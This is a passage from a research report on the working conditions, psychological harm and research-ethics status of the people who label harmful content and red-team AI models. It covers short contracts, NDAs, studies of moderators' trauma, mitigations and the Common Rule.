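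Pidoux and colleagues' questionnaire gives a rough idea of how common short contracts are. Of 63 people, 15 had contracts of less than three months, and 14 of those had worked for Sama. Seven had no contract. The most common length was six to 12 months, which 22 people had. Very short contracts may therefore have been more typical of Sama than of the industry as a whole. Sama has since promised to make one-year contracts its default where possible.

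### How platform workers differ

Platform workers usually have no salary and often get paid for a task only if the client accepts the result. Torres (2024) found that the terms of use let clients refuse work without giving the worker any way to respond. A worker whose work is refused loses the pay, gets a lower score, and can have their account cancelled.

Scale AI told Silva that people on its Remotasks platform choose when and how much they work. That freedom is real for someone with another income, but in Venezuela, where many people do this work full-time, Torres describes some workers waiting more than 12 to 15 hours a day, seven days a week, for tasks to appear. Fuentes, who has worked on platforms for over ten years, mainly for Appen, says in *Life of a Latin American Data Worker* (2024) that sometimes no tasks arrive for weeks.

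Employees of outsourcing firms can also go without pay between projects. Kenyan moderators told AlgorithmWatch that the firm stopped paying them for months while they were "on the bench" but expected them to stay available, and that some were never called back.

Pay also depends on where a worker lives. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* explains that AI companies pay what is customary in each country, and that the differences have created a black market in European accounts, which people in low-income countries can buy to get the higher rate. Silva recounts that workers in the United States who rated Google's AI output through Appen won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google ended the contract about a year later, saying it wanted to be more efficient.

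A platform can also leave a country at short notice. In March 2024 Remotasks closed thousands of accounts in Kenya and other African countries. Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* quotes an email telling workers that operations in their location would end on 8 March. In *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers* (2024), Mophat Okinyi, who checked labels on the OpenAI project and had also worked for Remotasks, interviewed people who had lost access.

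By his account, the payment service AirTM started investigating money from Remotasks in December 2023. It then froze workers' accounts, claiming that they had obtained the funds improperly, and returned the money to Remotasks. One man could no longer pay his rent. According to the closure email that Citizen Digital quotes, workers would be paid, but Okinyi writes that they were still demanding refunds of the money taken from their AirTM accounts.

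Some of the money may have come from fraudulent accounts, given the black market, but Okinyi's interviewees say they earned theirs. Either way, the workers could do little to contest the decision.

### Non-disclosure agreements

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids someone from revealing certain information. A client has good reasons to want one, since workers may see unreleased products or users' private messages. The two Sama agreements that Tighanimine and colleagues obtained go much further. They treat information about employees and the company's operations as confidential, which could cover hours, tasks and performance targets. The duty lasts five years after the job ends, and Sama can ask a court to order a former worker to keep quiet. When Sama first replied to one worker, it left out the page with both of these clauses.

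Many workers think their nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) bar them from speaking to anyone about their work. A Kenyan labeller whose employer worked for Meta and OpenAI told Equidem that he couldn't share anything with his family. Even if a court would never enforce an NDA that strictly, a worker on a short contract may not want to risk breaking it. In Pidoux and colleagues' questionnaire, 42 of 63 people named strict confidentiality agreements as a problem, and 52 feared reprisals for speaking up.

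Equidem's researchers encountered this fear when they sought interviews. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee (2025), in *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence*, report that 75 of the 105 workers they approached in Colombia refused, as did 68 of 110 in Kenya. Local organisers blamed NDAs. That is plausible, but people also decline because they are busy or have nothing to complain about, and the refusals alone can't show which reason mattered most.

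This makes it hard to say which way the evidence is biased. Contented workers may see no point in talking to a human rights group, which would make conditions look worse in the interviews than they are. But workers with the most to lose may also keep silent, so the worst cases could be missing.

A random sample would help, but researchers would need to know which companies employ the workers. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which annotation services they used for their AI models. Silva pieced together a list from public sources and found at least 30 suppliers to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The list is probably incomplete, and it doesn't show how many people each supplier uses or which of them handle harmful material.

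## Psychological harm and ways to reduce it

Several people who labelled text for OpenAI in Nairobi described nightmares, insomnia or panic attacks. But there seems to be no published clinical study of people who label harmful material for AI, and nearly all measurements of psychological harm come from studies of content moderators. These studies make it likely that safety labelling harms some workers, but they can't show how many.

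### How reading and watching can injure

People who live through an attack or an accident can develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The symptoms include nightmares, constant alertness to danger and unwanted memories that return without warning. Secondary traumatic stress is nearly the same set of symptoms in someone who knows of the event only through other people's accounts or recordings. Since 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has listed repeated or extreme exposure to the details of traumatic events as a possible cause of PTSD. Exposure through screens or pictures counts only if it is part of the person's job.

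*A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* (Woodhams and Duran, 2024) adapts a theory of PTSD in direct victims to people such as crime analysts and moderators. People normally store a memory together with its time and place, so they know that the event is over. A traumatic memory may consist mostly of raw sights and sounds, without that context. Similar sights or sounds can then bring the memory back and make the danger feel current. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that one former Facebook moderator in Kenya came to fear dotted patterns after seeing a picture of maggots crawling out of a decomposing hand. Avoiding reminders tends to keep the symptoms going, because the person never learns that the reminders are harmless.

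This theory gives some reason to worry about text as well as video. People who readily form vivid mental images seem to have more intrusive memories, and someone reading a description of abuse may picture the scene. Nobody seems to have tested this on labellers.

Repeated exposure can also make people numb. Moderators describe becoming cynical and detached, and they may become less able to feel compassion. Numbness may help someone get through a shift, but it can also keep harm from showing up in a survey that measures only distress.

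Moral injury is the guilt or shame people feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something they believe is deeply wrong. A labeller may feel it after reading about the abuse of a child they can't help, and a red-teamer may feel it after having to write such a scene.

### Diagnoses and surveys of moderators

Former Facebook moderators in Kenya sued Meta and Sama. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 of the 185 claimants. According to Stockwell, he classed 81% of those he assessed as having severe PTSD. In an affidavit quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Kanyanya said that many were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after they stopped moderating.

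That 81% is about 117 people. Even if none of the 41 claimants he didn't assess had severe PTSD, the rate among all 185 would be 63%, so who volunteered can't explain most of the result. But moderators with symptoms had more reason to join the claim, and everyone he assessed had a financial interest in the outcome. Many had also lost their jobs, which can itself cause depression and anxiety. The diagnoses are good evidence that many of these people were ill when he saw them, but weaker evidence of how often moderation makes people ill.

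In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators, mostly through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, who spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material. They also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people there who labelled data or provided technical support and didn't expect to see anything distressing. Trained clinical interviewers assessed both groups.

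The table shows their results alongside the Kenyan diagnoses and a survey of a different profession, *Assessing the psychological wellbeing and resilience of frontline health workers in Uganda*. The questionnaires only screen for a probable disorder. Both studies used the same depression questionnaire with the same cut-off.

| Group | Method | PTSD | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166 moderators, four countries | Questionnaire | 25.9% | 48.5% |
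| 19 moderators, Seattle | Questionnaire | 26.3% | 42.1% |
| The same 19 | Clinical interview | 5.3% (one person) | – |
| 26 labellers and support staff, Seattle | Questionnaire | 15.4% | 30.8% |
| The same 26 | Clinical interview | None | – |
| 144 former moderators, Kenya | Assessment for a lawsuit | 81% (severe) | – |
| 1,800 health workers, Uganda | Survey | 30.3% | 17.5% |

The measured rate of PTSD depends heavily on the method. Five of the Seattle moderators passed the PTSD threshold on the questionnaire, but the interviewers diagnosed only one. The international moderators had no such interviews, so their 25.9% may overestimate diagnosable PTSD. Gauthier and colleagues also report 47.8%, but only for the 90 moderators whose answers met the manual's definition of exposure to trauma.

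The comparison group matters just as much, because without one, the 42% rate of probable depression among moderators might be attributed to moderation. Among the labellers and support staff, 31% also passed the threshold, and with groups this small the gap could be chance. The Ugandan health workers had a higher rate of PTSD than the international moderators and a much lower rate of depression. Their jobs and lives differ too much for a direct comparison, but they show that a high rate of PTSD doesn't by itself show that disturbing content on a screen is the cause.

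The interviews did find some differences between the Seattle groups. Moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, a ratio consistent with six cases among the 19 moderators and one among the other 26 people. The interviewers also rated moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe, at an average of 4.86 against 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 80. The gap in PTSD scores is probably misleading, because the interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, and an average of 0.04 would result if one person scored 1 and the other 25 were counted as zero. The mood disorders are therefore better evidence of harm, although a few more or fewer cases would change the ratio a lot.

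People who choose moderation, or can't get other work, may differ from support staff in ways that affect their health, and Gauthier and colleagues did not interview any workers before they started the job. Random assignment would better show whether moderation itself harms health, though the groups were at least similar in age, education, income and working hours.

In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company in the entertainment industry, nearly two-thirds of them in Asia. About 24% had moderate to severe distress, compared with 35% in the researchers' earlier survey of anonymous online volunteers. The earlier figure may be higher because distressed people were more willing to answer, but the two groups also had different jobs and lived in different places.

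At this company, moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it less than monthly scored no lower than the weekly and monthly group. This pattern is consistent with exposure causing harm, but people who are already distressed may also find more of the material upsetting. Half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. Dealing with angry customers can also be hard on people, and the company had a wellbeing service designed for its moderators.

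Clinicians have also seen moderators outside lawsuits and surveys. In *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024) describe one patient with PTSD. A single case can show that the injury occurs, but not how common it is.

### What this means for people who label data for AI

The labellers in the Seattle study did ordinary work and didn't expect distressing content, so the study isn't evidence that data labelling is safe. People who label descriptions of child abuse to train a filter have more in common with the moderators.

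Data labellers may face a different level of risk from content moderators. OpenAI's labellers in Nairobi read text, while many moderators watch videos, which may be more vivid. The labellers also had minutes for each passage instead of seconds. But labellers may see a larger number of harmful items in an hour than a moderator whose queue includes spam.

The little evidence about AI labellers comes mainly from interviews. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people who post sensitive tasks on online platforms how they deal with risk. One recalled a worker who said a task had given him PTSD. Other workers had written to say they weren't prepared for the content and wanted a warning. These reports are second-hand, and 22 of the 23 interviewees were in the United States, so the study reveals little about labellers in Kenya or the Philippines.

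### Red-teaming

*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) announced a workshop on the people who do red teaming and noted that few studies, if any, had examined their work. The organisers included the founder of Microsoft's AI red team and a researcher who led red-teaming efforts at OpenAI, so companies knew about the question by then.

Red-teaming could do harm in ways that labelling doesn't, because red-teamers write some of the harmful material themselves, sometimes in the voice of a white supremacist. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that writing such material adds a risk of moral injury. They cite studies of American veterans in which those who had killed someone had more symptoms of PTSD than others with similar exposure to violence.

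Pretending to hurt someone can be stressful even when nobody is harmed, as in red-teaming. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character whenever she got a memory question wrong. The participants knew she wasn't real, but their bodies still showed signs of stress. The effect was weaker, but still present, when they could communicate with her only through text. The experiment doesn't show lasting injury, and red-teamers also know that their work is meant to prevent harm, which could protect them.

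*AURA* (2024) draws on surveys and interviews with moderators, labellers and red-teamers. Pendse and colleagues cite red-teamers who reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and guilt, and say some felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. Anthropic's American red-teamers mostly enjoyed the task, perhaps because they could avoid topics that upset them.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured participants' psychological state before and after a red-teaming session in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They asked 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, a group that people often look down on, to spend 45 minutes provoking chatbots into insulting people like them. Distress rose sharply, with an average increase slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes. Negative emotions rose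 by nearly as much, and participants afterwards thought that others valued their group less. Their personal self-esteem and positive emotions didn't change significantly.

The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants. Yet 14 said 45 minutes was too short and wanted to continue, so people can find the task both upsetting and absorbing.

Kim and colleagues had no control group, so some of the increase in distress could come from doing any demanding task for 45 minutes. They took the second measurement immediately afterwards, so they can't say how long the distress lasted. They also excluded seven applicants who already showed signs of trauma, which probably made the effect smaller than it would be in an unscreened workforce. A paid red-teamer might repeat the task every day for months, and nobody seems to have measured the effects of that.

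In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), red-teamers said that most companies offered no formal psychological support, and that colleagues looked after one another or endured the strain in silence. One described managers moving the testing of pornographic output from men to women because they thought it damaged men's health. This shifted the risk to women without reducing it.

Researchers know even less about red-teamers in lower-income countries. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, write that companies are increasingly trying to move red-teaming to outside vendors, often overseas, though they give no figures. If they are right, the people with the least power to refuse a task will do more of the work, and confidentiality agreements will make it harder to study them.

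Pendse and colleagues look for remedies in four other professions:

- **Actors** use "de-roling", a routine for leaving a character behind, and talk with one another about how the part felt. A red-teamer could use a separate account for attacks and log out of it at the end of a session.
- **Therapists** try to keep a varied caseload. Managers could likewise mix disturbing projects with other kinds.
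- **War photographers** learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more or missing deadlines, and limit their exposure when these appear. Some picture themselves putting on protective clothing before they look at violent images.
- **Content moderators** shrink images, turn off the sound and talk to colleagues who know the work.

Pendse and colleagues did not test any of these routines on red-teamers. The routines cost little, but they work only if the employer pays for the time they take. A red-teamer with a quota may skip the debriefing because it leaves less time for attacks.

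### Removing the risk before asking for consent

The Belmont Report says that researchers should expose people only to the risks a study requires, and should ask whether they need human subjects at all. Consent comes after these steps. By this standard, a labeller's signed consent doesn't excuse a risk that the client could have removed at little cost.

In data work, the rule means first asking whether a person needs to see the item. In 2022 Anthropic proposed having a language model compare two answers against a written list of principles and choose the less harmful one, a job people had done before. The method still relied partly on attacks that human red-teamers had written. By 2026, developers such as the ShieldCLIP team were using software to assign the first safety labels and people only to check a sample. Reusing old labels, as the GLiGuard team did, also spares people from reading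 new material.

Skipping human review makes a classifier less accurate, though in *Paved with True Intents* review improved the classifier only slightly. Whether such a gain justifies exposing workers depends on how disturbing the prompts are and how much damage the missed ones could do. A developer could at least compare the two before hiring anyone.

Automation doesn't always reduce the number of disturbing items people see. Suppose a batch of 1,000 passages contains 100 disturbing ones. If software clears the 900 harmless passages and sends the rest to people, they still read all 100, without the harmless ones in between. If each worker's daily quota stays the same, one person may now read as many disturbing passages in a day as ten people did before. Qian and colleagues note that as software takes over routine labelling, people are left with more of the complex and sensitive material.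 Workers benefit only when software also decides on the worst items, or when the client lowers the quotas. No one seems to have measured how AI-generated labels have affected the health of the remaining labellers.

#### Limits and rotation

Spence and DeMarco found that daily exposure to disturbing content was associated with more distress but weekly exposure wasn't, which suggests that days away from it might help. However, Gauthier and colleagues found no significant link between hours of exposure per day and either PTSD or depression. They concluded that the workplace and how workers cope matter as well as the amount of exposure.

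These findings may not conflict. Gauthier and colleagues' analysis also adjusted for how many intrusive memories people had and how distressing they were. If long hours cause these memories, and the memories lead to depression, adjusting for them hides part of the effect of the hours. A cap on daily exposure is therefore still a reasonable precaution, but neither study shows what the limit should be.

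Rotation means moving workers between disturbing and harmless tasks, or between kinds of disturbing content. Spence and DeMarco recommend it, but their survey didn't test it. Sama did the opposite on its OpenAI project, where each team handled a single subject. Specialists may label more consistently, but workers on the sexual abuse team got no relief from that subject during the project. Having a labeller spend half the week labelling street scenes would reduce exposure to disturbing content more clearly than moving them from sexual abuse to violence.

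#### Blurring, greyscale and sound

A labelling tool can blur an image until the worker chooses to reveal part of it, or show it in greyscale. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) summarises three earlier studies of such changes, which found benefits such as fewer negative feelings, without a loss of efficiency. Blurring is therefore one of the better-supported measures for improving how people feel while they work, but the studies don't establish that it prevents PTSD.

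Meta told Stockwell that moderators can blur graphic content or view it in black and white. It isn't clear whether the claimants in Kenya had these options throughout their employment, or how many used them, so their diagnoses don't show that blurring fails. Neither option would have helped much with the text passages OpenAI sent to Nairobi, since a labeller has to read the words to judge them.

Pleasant pictures may not help moderators. In another study that Savio and colleagues describe, researchers showed moderators cute or awe-inspiring images during breaks, and those with more than two years' experience reported higher stress.

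A visually demanding activity may work better. Woodhams and Duran cite evidence that such activities, done soon after a traumatic event, interfere with the storage of its images and lead to fewer intrusive memories. Qian and colleagues list the computer game Tetris as an example. Workers would need to be able to stop immediately after a disturbing item to do this, and a strict quota discourages stopping.

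#### Counselling, training and colleagues

The measured benefits of counselling are modest. Moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey who used their company's wellbeing service had less secondary trauma, but not significantly less general distress. Forty per cent of the moderators thought the service improved their mental health, and 61% said it made them feel heard or valued. People often seek help because they feel worse, so a simple comparison of users and non-users could hide a real benefit.

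Trust seems to matter, since moderators who worried about confidentiality had more distress, more secondary trauma and lower wellbeing. Workers whose contracts come up for renewal every few months have good reason to wonder what a company counsellor tells their manager. Independent counsellors might ease that fear. Offering counselling also doesn't guarantee its quality, as the dispute over Sama's service shows. According to DW's *Africa's content moderators want compensation for job trauma*, moderators at Majorel, another outsourcing firm, also called their support inadequate, which Majorel's owner, Teleperformance, denied.

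TaskUs, a large outsourcing firm, gives moderators paid time for resilience training, where they practise calming themselves and coping with stress. Savio and colleagues, who work for the company, followed 311 moderators, nearly all of them in Southeast Asia and India. Average secondary traumatic stress barely changed, from 21.1 in the first three months to 21.2 after about a year, on a scale of 10 to 50. Average burnout rose slightly, from 17.5 to 18.0. All four averages are in the scale's low range.

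The results are encouraging, but they don't show that the training worked, because every participant had access to it. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological risk, so its moderators may have been unusually resilient from the start. Only 131 people remained in the last survey, and the published averages suggest that the 180 who were missing had started with higher secondary stress than those who stayed (about 21.8, compared with 20.2). If more people in difficulty left, the later averages look better than they should.

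Talking to colleagues may help moderators as much as professional support does. Pendse and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which moderators who talked to colleagues had less distress, while use of mental health services made no significant difference. Among the international moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study, those who had told fewer people about their job had more severe PTSD symptoms and depression. Silence may make symptoms worse, or people may withdraw when they feel ill. Either way, this is a reason to narrow confidentiality agreements. An agreement can protect a client's product and still state plainly that workers may talk to family, doctors and each other about how the job affects them.

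Platform workers usually have no colleagues nearby and no company counsellor, so their protection depends mostly on the person who designs the task. Qian and colleagues found that task designers guessed how much workers could stand. One assumed that regular internet use had hardened workers, while another tested material with a research team to set a limit. One designer told workers they could leave a task at any time without it counting against them, but those who left early lost their pay. Kim and colleagues, working under the rules for academic research, promised full payment to anyone who stopped.

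## Whether data workers count as research participants

Kim and colleagues got approval from their university's ethics committee for their red-teaming study. A client that orders the same task from an outsourcing firm usually needs no such approval. The difference depends largely on who counts as a research participant. The most influential definition is in the Common Rule, a 1991 US regulation that grew out of the Belmont Report and served as a model for many other countries.

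### Three tasks under the Common Rule

The current wording is in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020). Research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject, the rule's term for a participant, is a living person about whom a researcher does at least one of two things:

- gets information by interacting with the person or intervening in their life, and then uses or analyses it
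- gets, uses or creates private information that could identify the person

Even exchanging messages can count as interaction. The rule binds only research that a federal agency conducts or supports, and institutions that have agreed to follow it. Shmueli, Fell and colleagues report in *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) that virtually all American universities apply it to every study, whoever pays. A company that funds its own work can ignore it. OpenAI itself paid for the labelling in Nairobi, so the rule almost certainly didn't apply. The definition still matters because journals and AI conferences rely on similar ideas when they ask authors about ethics review.

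Suppose a worker labels a passage as sexual content involving a minor, and the client uses the label to train a filter. The client gets the label through an interaction with the worker, at least indirectly. If the client also publishes its method, as OpenAI did, the project may count as research. But the label describes the passage rather than the worker, so it doesn't make the worker a human subject. The outsourcing firm may also record the worker's speed and accuracy. Those figures are about the worker, but the firm uses them to set bonuses rather than to produce general knowledge.

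A preference between two answers is harder to classify. Shmueli and colleagues cite guidance from the University of Washington that asking people what they think about something usually produces information about them. Kaushik, Lipton and London, in *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, quote Whittier College as saying that questions about things or products may fall outside the rule, for example when students are asked about cafeteria menus. The same worker ranking the same answers could therefore be a human subject at one institution and not at another.

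In some cases, the purpose of the ranking helps to settle whether the people doing it are research participants. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), researchers linked people's ratings of AI answers to their backgrounds and stated values to learn how preferences differ. They obtained ethics approval and informed consent, and paid £9 an hour. By contrast, a developer that pools rankings to train a reward model may have no interest in who gave them.

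In the third task, people do red-teaming while researchers study their reactions. Kim and colleagues' participants would be human subjects on any reading, because the researchers measured their distress and analysed how it changed. Without the questionnaires, the same people having the same upsetting conversations might no longer qualify, because their status depends on what the researchers record rather than how the work affects them. An employer that never asks its workers how they feel is therefore less likely to meet the definition of human subjects research than one that does.

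Anthropic's red-teaming project was somewhere in between. Ganguli and colleagues collected demographic details from 115 of the 324 red-teamers and statistically adjusted for each red-teamer's skill. They also asked people who reviewed transcripts of the attacks how they felt, and got 49 responses from 15 people. All this is information about workers in a published study, yet the project had only an "informal, internal" ethics review. The evidence that red-teamers enjoyed their task is also weaker than it first appears, because the published ratings are from people reviewing transcripts, not writing attacks.

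### Information about workers or only from them

Shmueli and colleagues argue that the rule can leave at-risk workers unprotected because its writers didn't foresee online data work. A worker's judgement about whether a post is hateful may reveal their politics, and a story they write may reveal more. Platforms also give researchers data they didn't ask for. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a large task platform, reports how long each worker took and gives each one a permanent ID linked to their name and bank account. Shmueli and colleagues hold that obtaining this ID is enough to require an initial review.

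They also point out that disturbing material may exceed "minimal risk", which the rule defines as no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations. By 2000, people annotating broadcast news for the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies language data to researchers, had already reported nightmares about the task.

Kaushik and colleagues think most labellers are better understood as extra research staff. Their main argument is that a task should have the same status whether a researcher or a hired worker does it. Researchers used to label their own data, and nobody considered them human subjects for doing so. Laboratory assistants also supply useful information without being human subjects.

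They overstate the disagreement by describing Shmueli and colleagues as suggesting that all such workers are human subjects. Shmueli and colleagues call the matter a grey area and warn that a blanket rule could put universities at a disadvantage compared with companies. Both groups agree that some workers qualify as human subjects and that others face risks without qualifying.

The symmetry argument is convincing for a labeller who applies a client's written categories, since an OpenAI employee could have done the same job. It is less convincing when researchers want the worker's own reaction. The PRISM team couldn't have replaced its raters with its own staff, and Kim and colleagues needed people who had experienced the stereotype they were testing. In such cases the study is partly about the workers, even if the task looks like ordinary data work.

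Kaushik and colleagues also identify a loophole. One team can collect data from workers, remove their names and publish it without analysing the workers themselves. A second team can then study the workers without contacting them, and neither project clearly needs review. Anthropic published its red-teamers' attacks with an arbitrary number for each person to allow further analysis, so anyone can examine how one person's attacks developed.

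*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reused the public PRISM data to study the raters, comparing what 1,396 people said they valued in AI answers with what they rewarded. The original study had gone through ethics review, so these raters had some protection, but other datasets may not have been reviewed. Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the Common Rule, so that a team planning to publish data that others could use to study the workers would need approval before collecting it. They admit that a team could still avoid review by splitting one study into two, and suggest that committees review linked projects together.

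### How often AI researchers report ethics review

In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) counted how many papers that collected data from online workers reported an ethics review, the workers' pay or their consent. They compared papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and Springer's AI journals with papers from the human-computer interaction conference CHI and Springer's psychology journals.

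| Venue and years | Papers | Reported ethics review | Reported pay | Reported consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018–2022 | 128 | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| NeurIPS, 2018–2021 | 143 | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| Springer AI journals, 2018–2021 | 275 | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| CHI, 2022 | 66 | 42% | 74% | 41% |
| Springer psychology journals, 2021 | 268 | 72% | 65% | 72% |

The gap is partly due to differences in the work, since 95% of the psychology papers studied people's behaviour, compared with 15% at NeurIPS. But even among behavioural papers, 45% at NeurIPS and 24% in the AI journals reported a review, compared with 73% in psychology. The remaining papers mostly used workers to label, rate or write material, and for these the rate works out at about 4% both at NeurIPS and in the AI journals. Some teams may have had a review without reporting it.

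Authors seem to disclose some things more often when asked directly. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist with questions about pay and ethics approval. The share of papers reporting pay rose from 12% to 54% in a year, while the share reporting an ethics review rose only from 18% to 19%. An hourly rate is easy to state, but authors may not have thought they needed a review.

McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, found a higher rate at NeurIPS for 2021 and 2022, where 54% of 304 papers reported independent review. At AAAI, another large AI conference, only 10% of 534 papers did. McKee counted all papers that collected new data from people, not just those using online workers, so the NeurIPS figure isn't clear evidence of improvement.

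Two papers from 2026 show how researchers answer checklist questions about ethics review. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) says its annotation didn't need approval because it was "innocuous". The *MemArena* (2026) team sought no review for its three unpaid annotators, citing minimal risk. The Common Rule doesn't let researchers exempt their own human-subjects research, but these two projects may not have involved human subjects as the rule defines them.

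*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives a more general reason. Its annotators compared rewritten safety policies and rated the clarity of test questions, which the paper classes as "work-for-hire annotation" below its institution's threshold for review. The material was harmless, so the classification mattered little. But if annotators fall below the threshold because they are hired for the work, then so does someone hired to label descriptions of child abuse.

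### The charge of a double standard

Platform workers can lack protection even when they count as research participants. Social scientists surveyed 1,477 Spanish-speaking microworkers, who do small online tasks, and interviewed 57 of them in 2021. The researchers accuse science of a double standard. Under research codes, participants can leave a study without penalty, but microworkers who leave a task usually lose the pay, and clients can refuse finished work without explanation. Ethics committees regularly approve studies run under these conditions.

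Two-thirds of their respondents did the work mainly because they urgently needed money. The researchers want committees to treat microworkers as vulnerable by default and to approve using them only if no suitable alternative exists. Committees would not accept low cost as a reason for using them.

The complaint about withdrawal is hard to rebut, but the remedy could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Academic surveys often pay better than other tasks, and 76% of the Venezuelan respondents said that conditions in their country kept them from finding a job. The researchers themselves recruited through a platform and paid $5.50 for a survey in Latin America and $7 in Spain. Requiring full payment for workers who withdraw and forbidding unexplained rejections would fix more of the problem with less harm to workers.

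Platforms that host psychology surveys also offer AI training tasks, so a worker may sign a consent form for a harmless survey and then label violent images without signing one.

### The argument from analogy

Even if Kaushik and colleagues are right that ordinary labellers are staff, research ethics might still show what the client owes them. Trial participants need protection partly because they take a risk for other people's benefit, often while poor, on terms set by a distant sponsor. Many safety labellers are in the same position. They read about abuse so that chatbot users don't have to, they need the money, and the client may be on another continent. On this argument, they deserve similar protection whatever their legal status.

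But much of this is also true of miners and garment workers, and few people think a mine needs a research ethics committee. The shared features show that workers deserve protection, but not that it should come from research ethics.

Uncertainty about the danger is a better reason to compare data workers to research participants. Regulators can set limits for dust or gas in mines because those hazards are well known, but nobody knows how much disturbing text or red-teaming is safe. Ethics committees have experience reviewing studies that expose people to risks nobody can yet measure well. This supports borrowing their methods for new or severe tasks, but not for routine ones such as drawing boxes around cars in images.

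There are also real differences between data work and a trial:

- **Wages.** A worker takes the job for the pay, while researchers usually describe payments to participants as compensation for their time. The wage is a real benefit, and for some workers the job is better than anything else available. But employers owe roofers both a wage and a safe roof, so paying labellers doesn't remove the duty to limit harm.
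- **Labour law and unions.** Employees can have legal rights and bargaining power that trial participants lack. A union can negotiate for better conditions, which is what data workers want according to Pidoux and colleagues, whereas an ethics committee might stop a project that they would rather keep. This is a strong reason to prefer labour protections where they work. It has much less force for platform workers classed as independent providers, or for employees who fear that speaking up will cost them their next contract.
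- **Commercial purpose.** Ethics committees weigh risks against the knowledge a study may produce, and a private filter may add little to public knowledge. But drug companies also run trials for profit, and nobody thinks this excuses them from protecting participants. McKee sees corporate involvement as a reason for more care, because a task may serve the company and harm the participant, who has far less money and legal help.

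The analogy therefore gives clients good reason to adopt particular safeguards from research without having to reclassify every labeller as a participant. McKee leans towards counting annotators as participants, because this would bring them oversight, but leaves the decision to AI researchers. Reclassification would do little for workers whose clients are not covered by the research rules.

### What an ethics committee could change

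The main benefit of committee review would be that someone outside the project examined the task before work began. A committee reviewing Sama's image pilot would have asked which images OpenAI wanted and whether collecting them was legal. Sama's staff raised their concerns only after the work had begun. A committee would also have checked what the text labellers knew before they agreed to the work, since this was a central complaint in their petition.

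Kim and colleagues' study is an example of a reviewed project. Their advertisement warned of offensive content, and participants confirmed their consent again at the start. Researchers with training in counselling watched for distress and could end the session. Afterwards, participants had a guided breathing exercise and a debriefing, and received contact details for free counselling, available for a week. They got $38 for two to two and a half hours, and one chose to stop the task ten minutes early.

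Some of these measures would be difficult for an employer to copy. The applicants Kim and colleagues turned away after screening for trauma lost only a single payment. An outsourcing firm that did the same would deny people a livelihood, so applicants would have a reason to hide their symptoms. A week of counselling is also too little for someone who has done the work for months.

Ethics committees are better placed to judge a task than an employment relationship. They worry about payments high enough to distort a participant's judgement, and may give less attention to wages that are too low. The NeurIPS code of ethics does require at least the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector". If that means the research team's country, an American team would owe a labeller in Nairobi the American minimum wage. Approving a task would still do nothing about one-week contracts, dismissals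 or reprisals against union members.

The biggest obstacle is that most commercial safety labelling doesn't require review by an ethics committee. A client could set up a committee voluntarily, and *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) recommends following the practices of ethics committees even where none has authority. But according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), crowdsourced red-teamers get only the safeguards that organisers are willing to provide. A company committee would change that only if it could stop a project over the client's objections.

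## When a deal that benefits both sides is exploitation

An ethics committee could have made sure that Sama's labellers knew what they were going to read, but it would have had less to say about whether roughly $1.50 an hour was fair pay for the work. Some of the workers also wanted the job enough to object when it ended. This makes exploitation hard to judge, because the charge implies that someone can agree to a deal, gain from it and still have a legitimate complaint.

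### Two kinds of exploitation

Much of the modern debate starts from Alan Wertheimer, a political scientist who later worked on bioethics at the US National Institutes of Health. In a lecture there, *Exploitation in Clinical Research* (2014), he separated harmful exploitation from exploitation that benefits both sides. A slave owner, for example, gains from people he harms, who never agreed to work for him. In an example where both sides benefit, a driver is stuck in a snowbank on a country road at night, and a passer-by who could pull the car out in two minutes asks for $200. The driver agrees and is better off than if nobody had stopped, but the passer-by still seems to have taken unfair advantage of her.

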